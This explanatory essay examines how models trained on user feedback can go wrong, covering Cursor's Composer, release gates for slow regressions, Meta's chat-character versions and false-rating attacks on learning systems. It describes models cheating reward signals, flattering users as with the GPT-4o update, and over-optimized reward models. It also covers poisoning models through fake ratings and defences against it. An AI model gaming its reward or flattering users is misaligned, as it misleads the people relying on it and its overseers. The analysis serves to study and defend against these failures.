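Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get something done and will react when it goes wrong, so each attempt to cheat becomes a kind of bug report. They say that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

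That condition is hard to meet, and neither of Cursor's own examples met it. Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions presumably annoyed users, but the rewards didn't reflect that annoyance. Jackson and colleagues say that staff monitoring, not complaints, exposed the unnecessary questions. They don't say how Cursor discovered the broken calls.

The argument is strongest for faults that users notice, dislike and react to before Cursor collects their feedback, typically within an hour. A program that crashes meets all three conditions, but a security hole usually meets none on the first day. The program works and the user keeps the edit, so the edit counts as a success in training. If somebody exploits the hole six months later, Composer will have gone through hundreds of versions by then.

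Users also reward some faults because they like them, which is why the GPT-4o update did well with the users in its trial. Programmers can discover that code doesn't work by running it, but a person who asks ChatGPT whether to quit a job may never learn that the advice was bad. User complaints are therefore a useful check on a coding tool's everyday reliability, but they don't replace trusted checks for security or honesty.

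Cursor expects Composer to work on longer tasks, with users judging a finished result instead of a single edit. This should make more faults visible, although feedback will arrive less often. The company is also exploring versions for particular organisations. Feedback from an organisation's own users would be more relevant but would come from fewer people. In a company with 50 programmers, one careless or hostile person is 2% of the users and may supply a far larger share of the feedback on a particular program.

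### Release gates in practice

Before each release, Cursor runs tests that include CursorBench, which the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as the company's benchmark of real-world software engineering. In its account of its five-hour cycle, Cursor doesn't say how many tasks the tests contain or how large a decline would stop a release.

Small declines between versions can add up. On a test with 500 tasks and a pass rate of 60%, the score has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a drop of a tenth of a point is too small to detect reliably. If every version were that much worse than the one before, the model would lose 10 points in 100 versions, which would take three weeks at Cursor's fastest pace. A developer who compares each version only with its predecessor could miss this decline, but also comparing it with a fixed older version would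 reveal the problem long before then.

Meta's chat characters went through 15 versions, and the checks on each version were slower and more varied. Automated safety tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) could block a version. Staff also tracked refusals, repetitive phrases and preachy answers. Finally, Nie and colleagues gave each new version to about 10% of users for a week and compared their behaviour with that of a control group. Seven of the eight versions they tested after the public launch increased how often and how much people used the characters.

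Version 12 was the exception. Nie and colleagues had two reward models that predicted annotators' preferences, one trained on conversations with ordinary users and one on conversations with internal testers. The model trained on user conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions, but the model trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, frequency of use hardly changed and the amount of use fell by 2.9%. Version 12 also used far too many emojis.

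Annotators' judgements were the main reward here, so giving users' ratings too much weight can't fully explain this failure. A reward model only approximates the judgements it learned from, and optimizing too hard against it produces answers that score well but that people don't like. Nie and colleagues now treat a very high score as a warning. They aim for a win rate of about 60%, try to stay below 65%, and look for disagreement between the two reward models.

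The three later versions stayed within this limit and increased use again. The team also changed its training data and its instructions to annotators during this time, so the limit may not explain the whole increase. A suitable limit for another product would probably be different. The live test measures how much people use the characters, so a version that made users dependent could easily pass it.

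For the same reason, a gate that relies on predicted reactions needs care. Han and colleagues found that predicted hearts closely matched actual hearts across ten versions, but Meta had not trained any of those versions directly to win hearts. Once a developer trains a model to raise the predicted score, that score may become a worse guide to what users will do and an even worse guide to the quality of the answers.

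### Attacks on ratings outside the laboratory

None of these failures involved an attacker. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning a deployed language model through user ratings.

Attackers have also given false feedback to other systems that learn from users. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) describes spammers who reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to shift Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, doesn't say whether any of these attempts got more spam through, or what share of the reports was false.

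Bursztein recommends limiting how much any user or internet address can contribute, either with a cap or by giving each further report less weight. For example, if a user's second report counts half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, 1,000 reports from one account count as about 7.5. But 1,000 accounts with one report each still count as 1,000, and he notes that limits like these have helped create a black market in accounts. Nie and colleagues similarly cap any one character's share of the conversations they select at 3%, though for variety rather than security.

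Bursztein also recommends running the new filter alongside the old one on the same emails to see what has changed, and releasing it only if it correctly classifies a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal messages. These precautions suit a spam filter, which makes one kind of decision about a stream of similar messages. But an attack on a chatbot could concern a single drug or software library that the golden dataset doesn't mention.

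The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that chatbots are safe from such attacks. Spammers make money from every message that gets through and can quickly see whether an attack has worked, while chatbot ratings may not yet offer such an easy profit. But a successful attack on one narrow subject would barely change overall ratings or general test results, the attacker would have good reason to keep quiet, and a company that discovered it might also say nothing.

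None of these developers has published a corruption rate for its feedback either. Han and colleagues say that user feedback is "occasionally adversarial" but don't say how often. Even a reported rate could mislead, because it depends on which messages are counted. Their training set contained 100,000 messages with hearts. At the natural rate of one heart per 1,000 messages, collecting that many would take about 100 million messages. A thousand false hearts would be 0.001% of the 100 million messages but 1% of the positive examples.

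A developer could estimate the overall rate of bad ratings by having trusted judges check a small random sample. Checking 1,000 ratings would give the share the judges disagree with to within about 3 percentage points. That share would include honest mistakes and differences of taste as well as attacks. To separate them, the developer would also need to look at which accounts the rejected ratings came from and whether those ratings clustered on particular subjects.
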